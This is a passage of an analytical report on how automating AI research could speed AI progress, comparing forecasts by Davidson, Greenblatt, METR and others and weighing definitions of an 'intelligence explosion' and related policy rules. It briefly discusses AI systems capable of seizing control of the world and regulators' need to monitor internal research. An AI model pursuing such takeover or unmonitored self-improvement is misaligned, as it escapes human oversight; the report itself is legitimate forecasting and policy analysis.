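| 2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With fixed compute, the pace falls back to its old level after a little over three years and then below it, because the old pace depended on a growing supply of chips. The first year of the burst still contains almost five years of software progress at the old pace, or 2.4 years of overall progress if half of that progress used to come from software.

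The last column shows how long each GPT-sized increment, about ten doublings of effective compute, takes this company. Before automation, an increment takes 26 months. The next four take 17, 11, 9 and 9 months. The first three of these each take less time than the one before, which fits the definition of accelerating progress, even though r is below 1 throughout. Someone who measured only the first two could easily conclude, wrongly, that the process would never stop accelerating.

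The settled pace can't last long either. If Forethought is right that software can improve by about twelve more orders of magnitude, it has about 40 doublings left. At one a month, those would run out in just over three years, and returns would probably fall well before then. A high multiplier therefore means a few years of fast progress at most, unless AI systems also find ways to improve chips.

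For chips, the jump might be smaller. Forethought cites interviews in which experts guessed that an AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as people would make hardware progress 2 to 4 times as fast over the following year. Finding a perfect chip design within two years might raise this to between 4 and 14 times.

### Greenblatt's argument

Davidson built his calculator after Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2026 that automation would greatly speed up progress even if the software loop did not sustain itself. Greenblatt gives two main reasons. The sudden increase in research labour speeds up progress until returns diminish, and additional computing power becomes more valuable after automation because it can run automated researchers as well as experiments.

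The first reason holds even without new chips. According to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, Greenblatt's median parameters with r set to 0.7 still produce 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with no growth in compute.

Greenblatt thinks this figure is too high because the model behind it goes straight from no automation to full automation. Slightly weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and used up many of the easy improvements. As a rough correction, he measured the starting speedup against AI systems from eight months earlier instead of against people working alone, which lowered the estimate to about 2.5 years of progress in the first year.

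He also looked at a run of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In this run, progress narrowly fails to become self-sustaining, and the year after full automation brings a little over two years' worth of progress. That is enough to go from AI that can do all AI research to AI that beats top human experts at practically every task a person can do remotely.

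During the same year, the model's multiplier for software research rises from 24 to 270. The multiplier compares research done with AI to what people alone could do at the same moment, when the easy ideas are gone and they would make almost no progress. The pace of progress relative to the years before automation rises far less than the multiplier does.

Greenblatt suspects that the model somewhat underestimates the speedup. Outside coding, it gives almost no weight to the speed and number of AI researchers, and it doesn't let a company switch to research that needs a lot of labour and little compute. But it represents how labour and experiments depend on each other in more detail than Forethought's simulation does, which makes it a useful check. Its estimate is close to Greenblatt's own lower figure.

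### The slow-corporation thought experiment

All these models require a starting speedup, and nobody has observed one. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate it by first considering a slowdown. They imagine three companies that each have the same total computing budget, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
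|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading company | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, with 200,000 copies of a top researcher that each think 50 times as fast as a person. SlowCorp has only a week to get its results, with fewer and less capable people.

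Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match its output in at most a tenth of the year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also bring at least a 10x speedup, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20x. Anyone who thinks losing labour would cripple a company but a similar gain would hardly help has to explain why today's companies happen to be right at the point where extra labour stops mattering.

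Several explanations are possible. Extra people help less when a company already has many, so the thought experiment cuts staff only fivefold but raises it fiftyfold. A week may also be too short to start anything, unlike a year. A few brilliant people may matter more than the rest, in which case removing them would hurt more than adding others would help.

A more serious explanation is that companies balance what they spend on people and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would produce very little, but a hundred times as much would hardly raise the harvest. They doubt that AI research is like this, because its compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, and research kept progressing at every ratio of chips to people.

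They also ask the reader to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are only as good as our median researcher. To the aliens, our companies would look like AutomatedCorp. The aliens could use the wheat argument to conclude that thinking at human speed would gain them little, and they would be wrong. Without an independent measurement of where the limits are, we can't know that we aren't making the same mistake.

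This seems a good reply to anyone who claims to know that extra labour is useless, but it doesn't establish the factor of 20. AutomatedCorp has 10 million researcher-years of labour and 10 million chip-years of compute, so each researcher gets one chip, and a fifth of the compute goes to running the researchers. At NormalCorp each researcher has 2,500 chips. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that better software has by then reduced the compute needed to train a GPT-4-level model to about 15,000 chip-hours. Even so, an automated researcher would have enough compute for only one such training run about every two years of its working time. The elasticity estimates don't show whether labour can make up for so few experiments.

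First-year progress rises less than proportionally with the starting speedup. In the fixed-compute example, doubling the starting speedup from 10 to 20 raises first-year progress from 2.4 years to 3.4, because a faster start uses up the easy improvements sooner. This fits the conclusion of Greenblatt and Lifland, who find it hard to see how a research speedup above 20 could produce less than three years of overall progress within a year.

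### Objections to a large speedup

Most of the AI researchers Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. A related objection concerns research judgment, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. People seem to acquire it mainly by seeing the results of many earlier experiments. If AI systems have only just reached the level of human researchers, it is unclear why they would need only half or a quarter as many experiments per success.

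Automated engineers could get more out of the same chips by speeding up the code that runs experiments, which amounts to having more compute. AI systems could also read the full record of every experiment a company has run, whereas human teams lose a lot of what they learn when they have to explain it to each other.

Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research needs less judgment than mathematics. Mathematicians value new concepts more than answers, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can test that. Patel cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining ideas already in circulation. Persistent AI systems with broad knowledge of neighbouring fields should be good at finding such combinations.

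The Transformer example is less persuasive than it looks because we now know which ideas to combine. Researchers at the time would have had to test many other combinations that didn't work. Making ideas easier to generate would give researchers more bad ideas to test as well as more good ones. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that show up in small, quick tests.

A critic of Greenblatt's argument thinks that even fully automated research might be no faster than research by people, because of how current models learn. A language model can reason perhaps 200 times as fast as a person, but it acquires deep new skills only when its developer trains the next version. Hard problems require researchers to learn something, use it, and then learn the next thing, and thinking quickly with fixed skills can't shorten that sequence. On this view, the speedup would come only after someone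 invented a faster way for models to learn, and nobody can predict when that will be.

The reply was that such systems would have automated perhaps 98% of AI research, and that the missing part is the ability to find new methods. The critic disagreed, saying the systems would do everything, but slowly. They disagree partly about what full automation means, but the point about speed is a good one. If new versions arrive every three months and research is to go ten times as fast, each training run has to teach a model what human researchers would learn in two and a half years. That is plausible where a computer can check the work and generate endless practice. It is much less plausible for skills that come from seeing long projects succeed or fail.

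Compute growth may also slow before automation arrives, though companies are still expanding fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. Greenblatt expects compute growth to slow by around 2030, as the necessary investments become extreme and AI chips take up most of the capacity of chip factories.

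Slower growth directly weakens his second reason, since there would be less new compute to benefit from. It also lowers the pace before automation, so the same progress afterward would look like a bigger speedup. Someone who forecasts "three times as fast" should say whether that means three times the 2026 pace or three times the pace just before automation.

Gradual automation is the least damaging of these objections. If AI systems take over research bit by bit, they make easy improvements before full automation, so the final step adds less. Greenblatt's reduction from 3.5 years to 2.5 applies to the twelve months after full automation, but the total gain over the entire transition may be just as large.

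### What the measurements of productivity show

Until 2026, the best evidence on how much AI helps programmers came from METR's randomised trials. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

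A follow-up with newer tools suggested a speedup instead. With AI, tasks took about 18% less time among developers who returned from the first trial and about 4% less among new recruits, though both error ranges included no effect. But the method was becoming unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial was thus losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Task time had also become hard to measure, because developers could leave several agents working and do something else. METR (2026) presents the new data in its February progress report as part of an effort to find better ways to assess the acceleration of AI research.

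So the follow-up probably underestimates the benefit, and nobody knows by how much. The finding that holds up best from the first trial is that developers' estimates differed from the measured effect by about 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong. That is a reason to be careful with all the surveys that followed.

| Source of the figure | What staff or the company reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Median 2 times as productive, answers from 1.3 to 8 times |
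| Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 times as productive |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | About 12 times |
| Lines of code per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the earlier level |

The last figure is a count, but it's the weakest guide to useful work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says it almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it measures quantity, not quality. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people judge such effects badly.

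The growth in the reported gains may be more informative than their size. If staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time, a rise from 2 to 12 within a year still means a large increase. But people may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

Other figures measure how much of the work AI does. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest 10% of AI users among researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Both figures show fast adoption, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive, and the spending on agents may not pay off.

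The NanoGPT speedrun measures research results instead. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in January 2025, a fifteenfold speedup in under eight months. Over the following six months it fell by only a few per cent. People did most of this work, so the record is little evidence of how much AI helps. The pattern resembles the fixed-compute case, where a burst of effort on the same chips brings very fast progress that soon slows, although the number of participants also varied.

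### Why a faster task is not an equally faster research programme

Suppose coding takes up 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The other 60% of their work takes as long as before, so a month's work now takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 months, and researchers are 1.56 times as fast overall. AI progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and some progress comes from bigger training runs.

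Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quantifies the last two steps. It assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the product of labour speed to the power 0.55 and experimental compute to the power 0.45, and that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress. The tenfold gain on a very common task, which makes researchers 1.56 times as fast, then makes research 1.28 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.19 times as fast.

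That example matches what some insiders thought early in 2026. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. After Anthropic published its fourfold figure in April, Redwood Research guessed that the company's staff were only about 1.55 times as fast.

Much of the gap between 4 and 1.55 may come from what people mean by productivity. Redwood Research separates several meanings:

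- Everyone at the company does everything faster, including meetings, reading and thinking.
- The company has that many more people of the same quality.
- Last week's work would have taken that much longer without AI.
- AI does a certain share of the work.

A fourfold gain of the first kind is worth much more than a fourfold gain of any other kind. Having four times as many people helps less because they get in each other's way. Estimating that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI can overstate the gain, because the staff may have done things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a fifth version of a chart. An employee who answers "four times" could mean any of these.

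Even a true fourfold gain in everyone's speed would make research only 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take a gain of about 5.3 times by this formula, and about 8 times in the AI Futures Model. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The gain needed is about 21 times at 0.3 and under 4 times at 0.7. Anthropic had claimed that a doubling would need roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about a fortyfold gain. With an exponent of 0.55, a gain that large would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

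Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. To double overall progress, software must improve two to three times as fast, because the rest of the progress comes from compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy improvements have also been running out faster since the acceleration began, so she raises the estimate to about 10. She notes that this is close to the staff's informal figure of 12, though both numbers are very uncertain.

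The estimate is much lower under less pessimistic assumptions about how much acceleration AI has to account for. METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, which would make AI responsible for a speedup of about 1.8x. By Redwood Research's formula, that requires staff to work about four times as fast. If the true acceleration is 1.4x, the figure METR gets when it includes other companies' models, staff need to work only about twice as fast. But the formula omits the extra difficulty that Cotra adds because some improvements have already been used up.

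Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, while Anthropic's own estimate in September was at least 1.5. Either AI help must have grown quickly since the spring, or the early guesses were too low. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, but growth in the compute used for experiments may have contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips lowers AI's share of the acceleration from about 80% to less than half. One could reply that the company bought the chips because AI had made them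 more useful, so AI still deserves some of the credit. The distinction matters for forecasts because AI help can grow with the next model, while more chips have to be manufactured.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that a faster research programme means faster progress. In software engineering, AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet teams release products only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress in science has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown, because researchers who consult the same few models tend to have the same ideas. He expects that companies will give AI every task they can specify, but that people will remain a bottleneck in the work between tasks.

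Useless output shows up sooner in AI research than in most science, because a company can train a model and test whether it is better. Narayanan's argument is therefore weaker when applied to benchmark scores and training efficiency, the main subjects of the evidence from Anthropic. It remains strong for open-ended work, where neither the staff surveys nor the benchmarks measure whether a faster researcher is making progress.

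## Deciding whether a speedup without acceleration is an intelligence explosion

Suppose automation makes AI progress ten times as fast and the pace then holds steady for years. Some researchers would call that an intelligence explosion and others would not, even if they agreed on when each new capability would arrive. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because forecasts and policy proposals use the term. For example, a "50% chance of an intelligence explosion" means little unless we know what the forecaster would count as one.

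### What published definitions require

Definitions combine four requirements in different ways: speed, continuing acceleration, self-amplification (better AI helps to produce still better AI) and a superhuman end state.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) says an intelligence explosion occurs when each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, whether or not the generations come faster and faster. The process has to end in AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, but each main step may take decades. He also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a company that runs human-level AI researchers ten times as fast has not started an explosion in his sense until those researchers build something smarter than people.

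Self-amplification alone is a weak requirement. In one of Chalmers's examples, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation designs a better one, but the total gain is only about 21%.

Reaching superhuman intelligence is also too weak a test for an intelligence explosion without a time limit. The economist Robin Hanson objected that people are already on the way there, because average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that rising scores would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. He defines an explosion as a *rapid* rise to superintelligence.

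Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. Hanson had modelled an economy that runs on computer copies of human minds and doubles in a matter of months. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as an intelligence explosion, because nobody in Hanson's model is smarter than today's people. His criterion is the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence, which he compares to k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a nuclear reactor. If k is below 1, the process dies out, and if it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. An explosion needs k to be well above 1 and each round of improvement to happen quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

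Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence by its length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of one chapter, Bostrom expects self-improvement to take hold at a "crossover", when the AI does much of the work of improving itself. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely. In his basic equation, the rate of progress is the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. A single tenfold rise in effort, at constant difficulty, would therefore produce a steady tenfold speedup. Bostrom's three classes don't require acceleration, although he expects it.

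Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his Situational Awareness series, sets a threshold for speed. It describes an intelligence explosion that compresses a decade of algorithmic progress, worth at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute, into a year or less and ends in vastly superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner thinks the evidence favours acceleration, but his argument does not rely on it. He argues that going from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would probably outweigh diminishing returns for several orders of magnitude, even if the process could not sustain itself indefinitely.

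Other writers require acceleration. Eth and Davidson define an intelligence explosion as very rapid and accelerating progress that results in significantly superhuman AI. They argue separately that the huge number of automated researchers makes progress much faster and that the returns to research determine whether it then gets faster still. Greenblatt uses the name "software-only singularity" for a process in which r stays significantly above 1 for long enough to produce a lot of progress, such as four years' worth in one year.

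Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the strictest definition of an intelligence explosion and argues that one is unlikely to happen. His definition requires a sustained period of accelerating growth that takes AI orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence and causes a fundamental break in history. He notes that exponential growth is steady in relative terms, where going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same growth as going from 2 to 4, but accelerates in absolute terms, where it is the same as going from 2 to 3. Even if exponential growth counts as accelerating, he adds, it is often too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

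### Two definitions in one paper

In the summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues describe a software intelligence explosion as "rapid and accelerating AI progress", but their footnote on acceleration allows an explosion without it.

The footnote is probably the better guide to what Davidson and colleagues mean, since it addresses the question directly, and the summary describes the case they consider most important. Treating a software explosion as a stricter type of intelligence explosion wouldn't reconcile the two, because the paper gives about a 50% chance that a software explosion would accelerate, and that chance would be 100% if acceleration were part of the definition.

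They also decline to say how fast progress has to be, and call any exact threshold "ultimately fairly arbitrary". That is reasonable in a paper about feedback loops. But without a threshold or a requirement of acceleration, their definition requires only that a feedback loop make AI progress fast. In another footnote they write that the pace could rise by a factor of 2 or 100 during the transition to AI-driven research. A factor of 100 is plainly fast, but we can't tell from their definition whether a factor of 2 is an explosion.

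### Four paths

To see how much the definitions differ, suppose that each GPT-sized increment takes three years before automation, and consider four paths after it.

- **Steady twofold speedup:** every increment takes 18 months.
- **Steady tenfold speedup:** every increment takes 3.6 months.
- **Burst that fades:** the first increment takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The fifth takes almost five years, longer than before automation.
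- **Slow progress that keeps accelerating:** the first increment takes three years, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose also that a feedback loop drives each path, and that two increments beyond full automation are enough for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner makes a similar assumption when he compares the gain to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Definition | Main requirements | Steady twofold | Steady tenfold | Burst that fades | Slow but accelerating |
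|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Self-amplification; superintelligence within decades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | High returns on self-improvement; fast in human terms | No | Perhaps | No | Not at first |
| Bostrom's fast or moderate takeoff | Superintelligence within years | Yes, in 3 years | Yes, in 7 months | Yes, in 11 months | Yes, in under 6 years |
| Aschenbrenner | A decade of progress in a year; vastly superhuman AI | No | Yes | Nearly | After 27 years |
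| Davidson and colleagues (footnote) | Fast progress from a feedback loop | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Once it is fast |
| Eth and Davidson | Very rapid and accelerating; superhuman AI | No | No | No | Once it is very rapid |
| Greenblatt | r above 1; about four years of progress in one | No | No | No | After 23 years |
| Thorstad | Sustained acceleration over orders of magnitude | Only in absolute terms | Only in absolute terms | No | Yes, if it lasts |

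Bostrom's "moderate" class is too wide to distinguish between these paths. It even includes progress at the old pace, which would take six years to produce two increments.

The burst shows that a threshold for speed and a threshold for size can give different results. Its first year brings about six years' worth of progress, less than Aschenbrenner's threshold of a decade, but about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, more than his threshold of five. The burst also exceeds Greenblatt's threshold of four years of progress in one year, and fails his definition only because r is below 1.

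On paper, the slow path passes the strictest tests, but only after a very long time. It would need 14 increments before it delivered four years of progress in one year, and Forethought's estimates of the physical limits allow only about 11, even with better chips and all the sun's energy. So a definition that considers only whether progress accelerates can include a path that never becomes fast and exclude one that produces superintelligence within eight months.

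### Ten increments against two

The slow path accelerates only weakly, so a fairer comparison for the steady tenfold speedup is a path that accelerates much more. Suppose that automation at first only doubles the pace, so the next increment takes 1.5 years instead of three, but each later increment takes 70% as long as the one before. The first four increments then take 18, 12.6, 8.8 and 6.2 months.

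| Time since automation | Increments completed at a steady tenfold pace | Increments completed on the accelerating path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 0 |
| 2 years | 6 | 1 |
| 3 years | 10 | 2 |
| 4 years | 13 | 4 |
| 4.9 years | 16 | 10 |

After three years, the steady path has completed ten increments and the accelerating path only two. The waits on the accelerating path add up to

1.5 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 1.5 / (1 − 0.7) = 5 years

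so in the model it completes infinitely many increments before the end of year five. It overtakes the steady path only about five days before then, during its 17th increment, which takes less than two days.

Real AI development is unlikely to reach the point where the accelerating path catches up. If Forethought is right that software alone has room for about four increments, the steady path reaches the limit after 14 months and the accelerating path after almost four years. With room for 11, the steady path gets there about a year and a half earlier. Companies also can't train a new leading model in two days with today's methods. If every increment took at least three months, the accelerating path would need more than 17 years to catch up.

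How much acceleration matters depends on the starting speeds. If automation produced a tenfold speedup and each later increment took 70% as long as the one before, the first four increments would take 9 months, compared with 14 at a constant tenfold speedup. Most of the time saved relative to the old pace would come from the initial jump.

### Every speedup accelerates for a while

Progress can't reach a faster pace without accelerating at some point. Suppose AI systems take over research gradually, and successive equal increments of progress take 36, 20, 8, 3.6, 3.6 and 3.6 months. The second, third and fourth increments each take less time than the one before, so progress accelerates over the whole period, but there is no acceleration if we measure only from full automation, when an increment already takes 3.6 months.

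A definition that requires acceleration therefore has to specify a starting point, because otherwise every speedup qualifies, however small. But whether a speedup counts as an intelligence explosion can then depend on when full automation happened, which may be hard to date. In Ord's phases of an explosion, for example, much of the acceleration comes while AI systems are still taking over the work.

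The definition also has to say how long acceleration must last. In the earlier example with growing computing power and an r of two thirds, three consecutive increments each arrived sooner than the one before, although the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration. Greenblatt avoids this problem by requiring an r significantly above 1. This requirement is precise in a model but much harder to apply to a real company, because nobody can yet measure r well enough.

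Hardly anyone doubts that progress would accelerate on the way to a tenfold speedup. People disagree about whether the pace would keep rising, hold steady or fall once AI systems do all the research. Yudkowsky writes that "[c]hoice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality," so no definition can settle that disagreement.

### The case for counting speed alone

If the term is meant to warn people how little time they would have, speed is what matters. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to deal with major challenges far faster than its institutions are designed to, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

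Suppose a legislature needs two years to write a law and bring it into force. At the old pace, AI advances by two thirds of an increment in that time. At a steady tenfold pace, it advances by almost seven increments, if the limits allow it. The law would be just as outdated if AI made the same total advance at an accelerating pace.

Ord makes the same point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, although most of the paper is about growth that steepens. If AI progress followed the human-only path ten times as fast, society would get a decade of progress every year. The shape of the curve wouldn't change, but many of the dangers would be the same as with steepening growth. Faster progress may outrun safety research and public understanding. Larger jumps between released models would also give society less chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. A lead over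 a competitor would matter more too, since a company six months behind trails by a sixth of an increment at the old pace and by one and two thirds at the tenfold pace.

The world's first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky uses to introduce k, shows how much speed can matter when two growth curves have the same shape. In Chicago in 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings. The reaction was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the same k had applied to the prompt neutrons alone (those released immediately), the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. The growth would still have been an ordinary exponential, but Fermi would not have had time to shut the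 reaction down.

Greenblatt and Mallen recommend asking directly whether AI companies could build systems capable of seizing control of the world before they have used AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. Accelerating software progress could bring this about, but so could a one-time speedup, or ordinary progress if one new method opened up many easy improvements. A government worried about this outcome has little reason to care which of these causes it.

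Counting speed also keeps attention on scenarios that skeptics take seriously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety. If only the extreme cases count as explosions, readers told that an explosion is improbable may wrongly conclude that rapid, dangerous change is improbable too.

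### The case for requiring more than speed

The main objection to counting a speedup alone as an intelligence explosion is that ordinary productivity gains would also qualify. After the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose 2.3 times as fast as it had among ordinary language models. People invented most of the methods behind that change. If doubling the pace were enough, the first intelligence explosion would have begun in 2024. By that standard, a company could also start one by spending more on chips, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

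A higher threshold, such as tenfold, would exclude these cases but would not remove the objection. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines. A company's tenfold jump from an unusually good human idea would deserve attention, but it would be a different kind of event and would give no reason to expect a second jump.

Another objection is that a fast, steady pace is easier to plan for than an accelerating one. If increments have taken 3.6 months each, a planner can reasonably expect about three more in the coming year. If each has taken half as long as the one before, a small error in the estimate greatly changes the forecast. Both cases require a lot of preparation, but the second requires a larger margin of safety.

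A looser definition can also make weak evidence look strong. If "intelligence explosion" also covers a temporary speedup, evidence for the speedup can seem to support the much stronger claim of sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude. Thorstad argues that this stronger claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly good evidence. As a warning, he cites world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. One famous model from that period implied an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

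These objections are good reasons to require self-amplification, but they don't show that an explosion has to keep accelerating. A feedback loop can contribute most of a speedup and still settle at a steady pace. In Davidson's calculation with r at two thirds, automation speeds up software progress by a factor of 4.5, and the loop contributes a factor of 3.

Fermi's reactor behaved in the same way before it became self-sustaining. Each time his team pulled the control rod out a little, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. If each neutron produces 0.9 new ones on average (k = 0.9), every neutron that enters leads to ten in total, counting itself, so nine tenths of them come from the reaction. Above the critical point, the number doubled at regular intervals, which is steady growth as this report defines it for AI progress. Yudkowsky warns against arguing from uranium to AI, but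 the comparison does show that the word "explosion" need not imply a rising percentage growth rate, since a chain reaction can explode at a constant one.

The most useful definition of an intelligence explosion therefore seems to be a large, fast gain in capability, most of which would not happen if companies stopped using better AI to improve AI. This includes a steady tenfold speedup from automated research, as well as a burst that fades, if it is big enough. It excludes gains from extra spending on chips or from good human ideas, unless AI contributed most of the gain. One can then say separately whether the pace is rising, steady or falling.

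### Where to put the threshold

Any such definition still needs a threshold. Greenblatt's example is four years of progress in one year. A more exact version, in the discussion under Greenblatt and Mallen's post, requires a gain in effective compute of more than 500-fold above the trend, or roughly five years of algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner's figure is a decade of progress in a year. A commenter on Thorstad's paper suggested using economic growth instead, with a threshold of more than tenfold in ten years. Steady growth of 26% a year would meet that threshold.

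The size of the speedup required may matter more than whether the definition requires acceleration. Davidson estimates that, without runaway acceleration, progress would settle at two to three times the old pace. Greenblatt estimates that, with r below 1, the first year after automation would bring 2.5 to 3.5 years of progress. If the threshold is four years of progress in one year, current central estimates imply no explosion unless r is above 1, even on a definition that ignores acceleration.

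If the threshold is a twofold speedup, an intelligence explosion may already be under way at Anthropic, where METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and tentatively attributed most of the increase to AI. Few people would call that an intelligence explosion, which is a good reason to set the threshold higher. No number between four and ten is a natural cutoff, so forecasters can only state which one they are using.

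A speed threshold, such as four years of progress in one, also needs a fixed baseline, since progress may slow down before automation arrives. Stating the threshold in increments per year avoids the ambiguity. If an increment took three years at the old pace, this threshold is one and a third increments a year.

### What the choice changes

Two people with the same beliefs can publish different forecasts. As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster gives the following odds for what happens after full automation.

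| | Keeps accelerating | Does not keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches four years of progress in one | 40% | 10% |
| Never gets that fast | 10% | 40% |

The chance of an intelligence explosion is 40% if the definition requires both speed and acceleration, 50% if only speed counts or only acceleration counts, and 60% if either is enough. This dependence on the definition is one reason to be careful with the 50% that Davidson and colleagues give for accelerating software progress. Their estimate includes slow acceleration, excludes fast progress that doesn't accelerate, and doesn't account for obstacles such as regulation. A forecast is much easier to check if it states the scale, the amount of progress on it and the period, for example "at least 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index within twelve months".

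The choice also affects how early a warning can come. At a steady tenfold pace, the first increment after automation takes 3.6 months, and its speed alone is enough to raise an alarm. Establishing whether the pace is still rising takes at least three increments, or almost eleven months. If two increments are enough to reach superintelligence, AI would by then have been superintelligent for more than three months. If the three increments took equally long, an observer waiting for acceleration would report that no explosion had occurred.

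On a path where the first increment takes 1.5 years, observers have more than three years to watch the first three increments, so speed is the better trigger for an immediate response. Acceleration is more useful for estimating how much time remains, although Yudkowsky notes that growth records alone rarely show whether a gain was one-time.

Ord's policy options include speed limits on the monthly rise in capability, compulsory pauses at set capability levels and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement. A rule allowing at most one GPT-sized increment a year would restrict the steady tenfold path and the burst within four months. It would never affect the steady twofold path, and would not affect the slow but accelerating path for about 20 years. Another rule might require companies to pause once three increments in a row have each arrived sooner than the last. If increments are counted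 from full automation, this rule would never stop the steady tenfold path or the burst. It would stop the slow path after about ten years, even though the latest increment had taken more than two years.

A pause at a fixed capability level doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, so it avoids the dispute. Speed still affects how well the pause works, because at the tenfold pace a company that tested its models every six months could pass the level and gain more than a full increment before the next test.

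Eth and Davidson point out that thresholds based on computing power fail in a fast software explosion, because a company can make its models far more capable without using more chips. A large speedup causes the same problem even without acceleration. Suppose a law applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, a company needs a year before it can match a model at that threshold with 10^25 operations. At ten times that pace, it needs about five weeks, even if the pace never rises again. Eth and Davidson recommend that regulators also monitor research inside the companies and evaluate the strongest systems in internal use, and a steady speedup would require the same measures.

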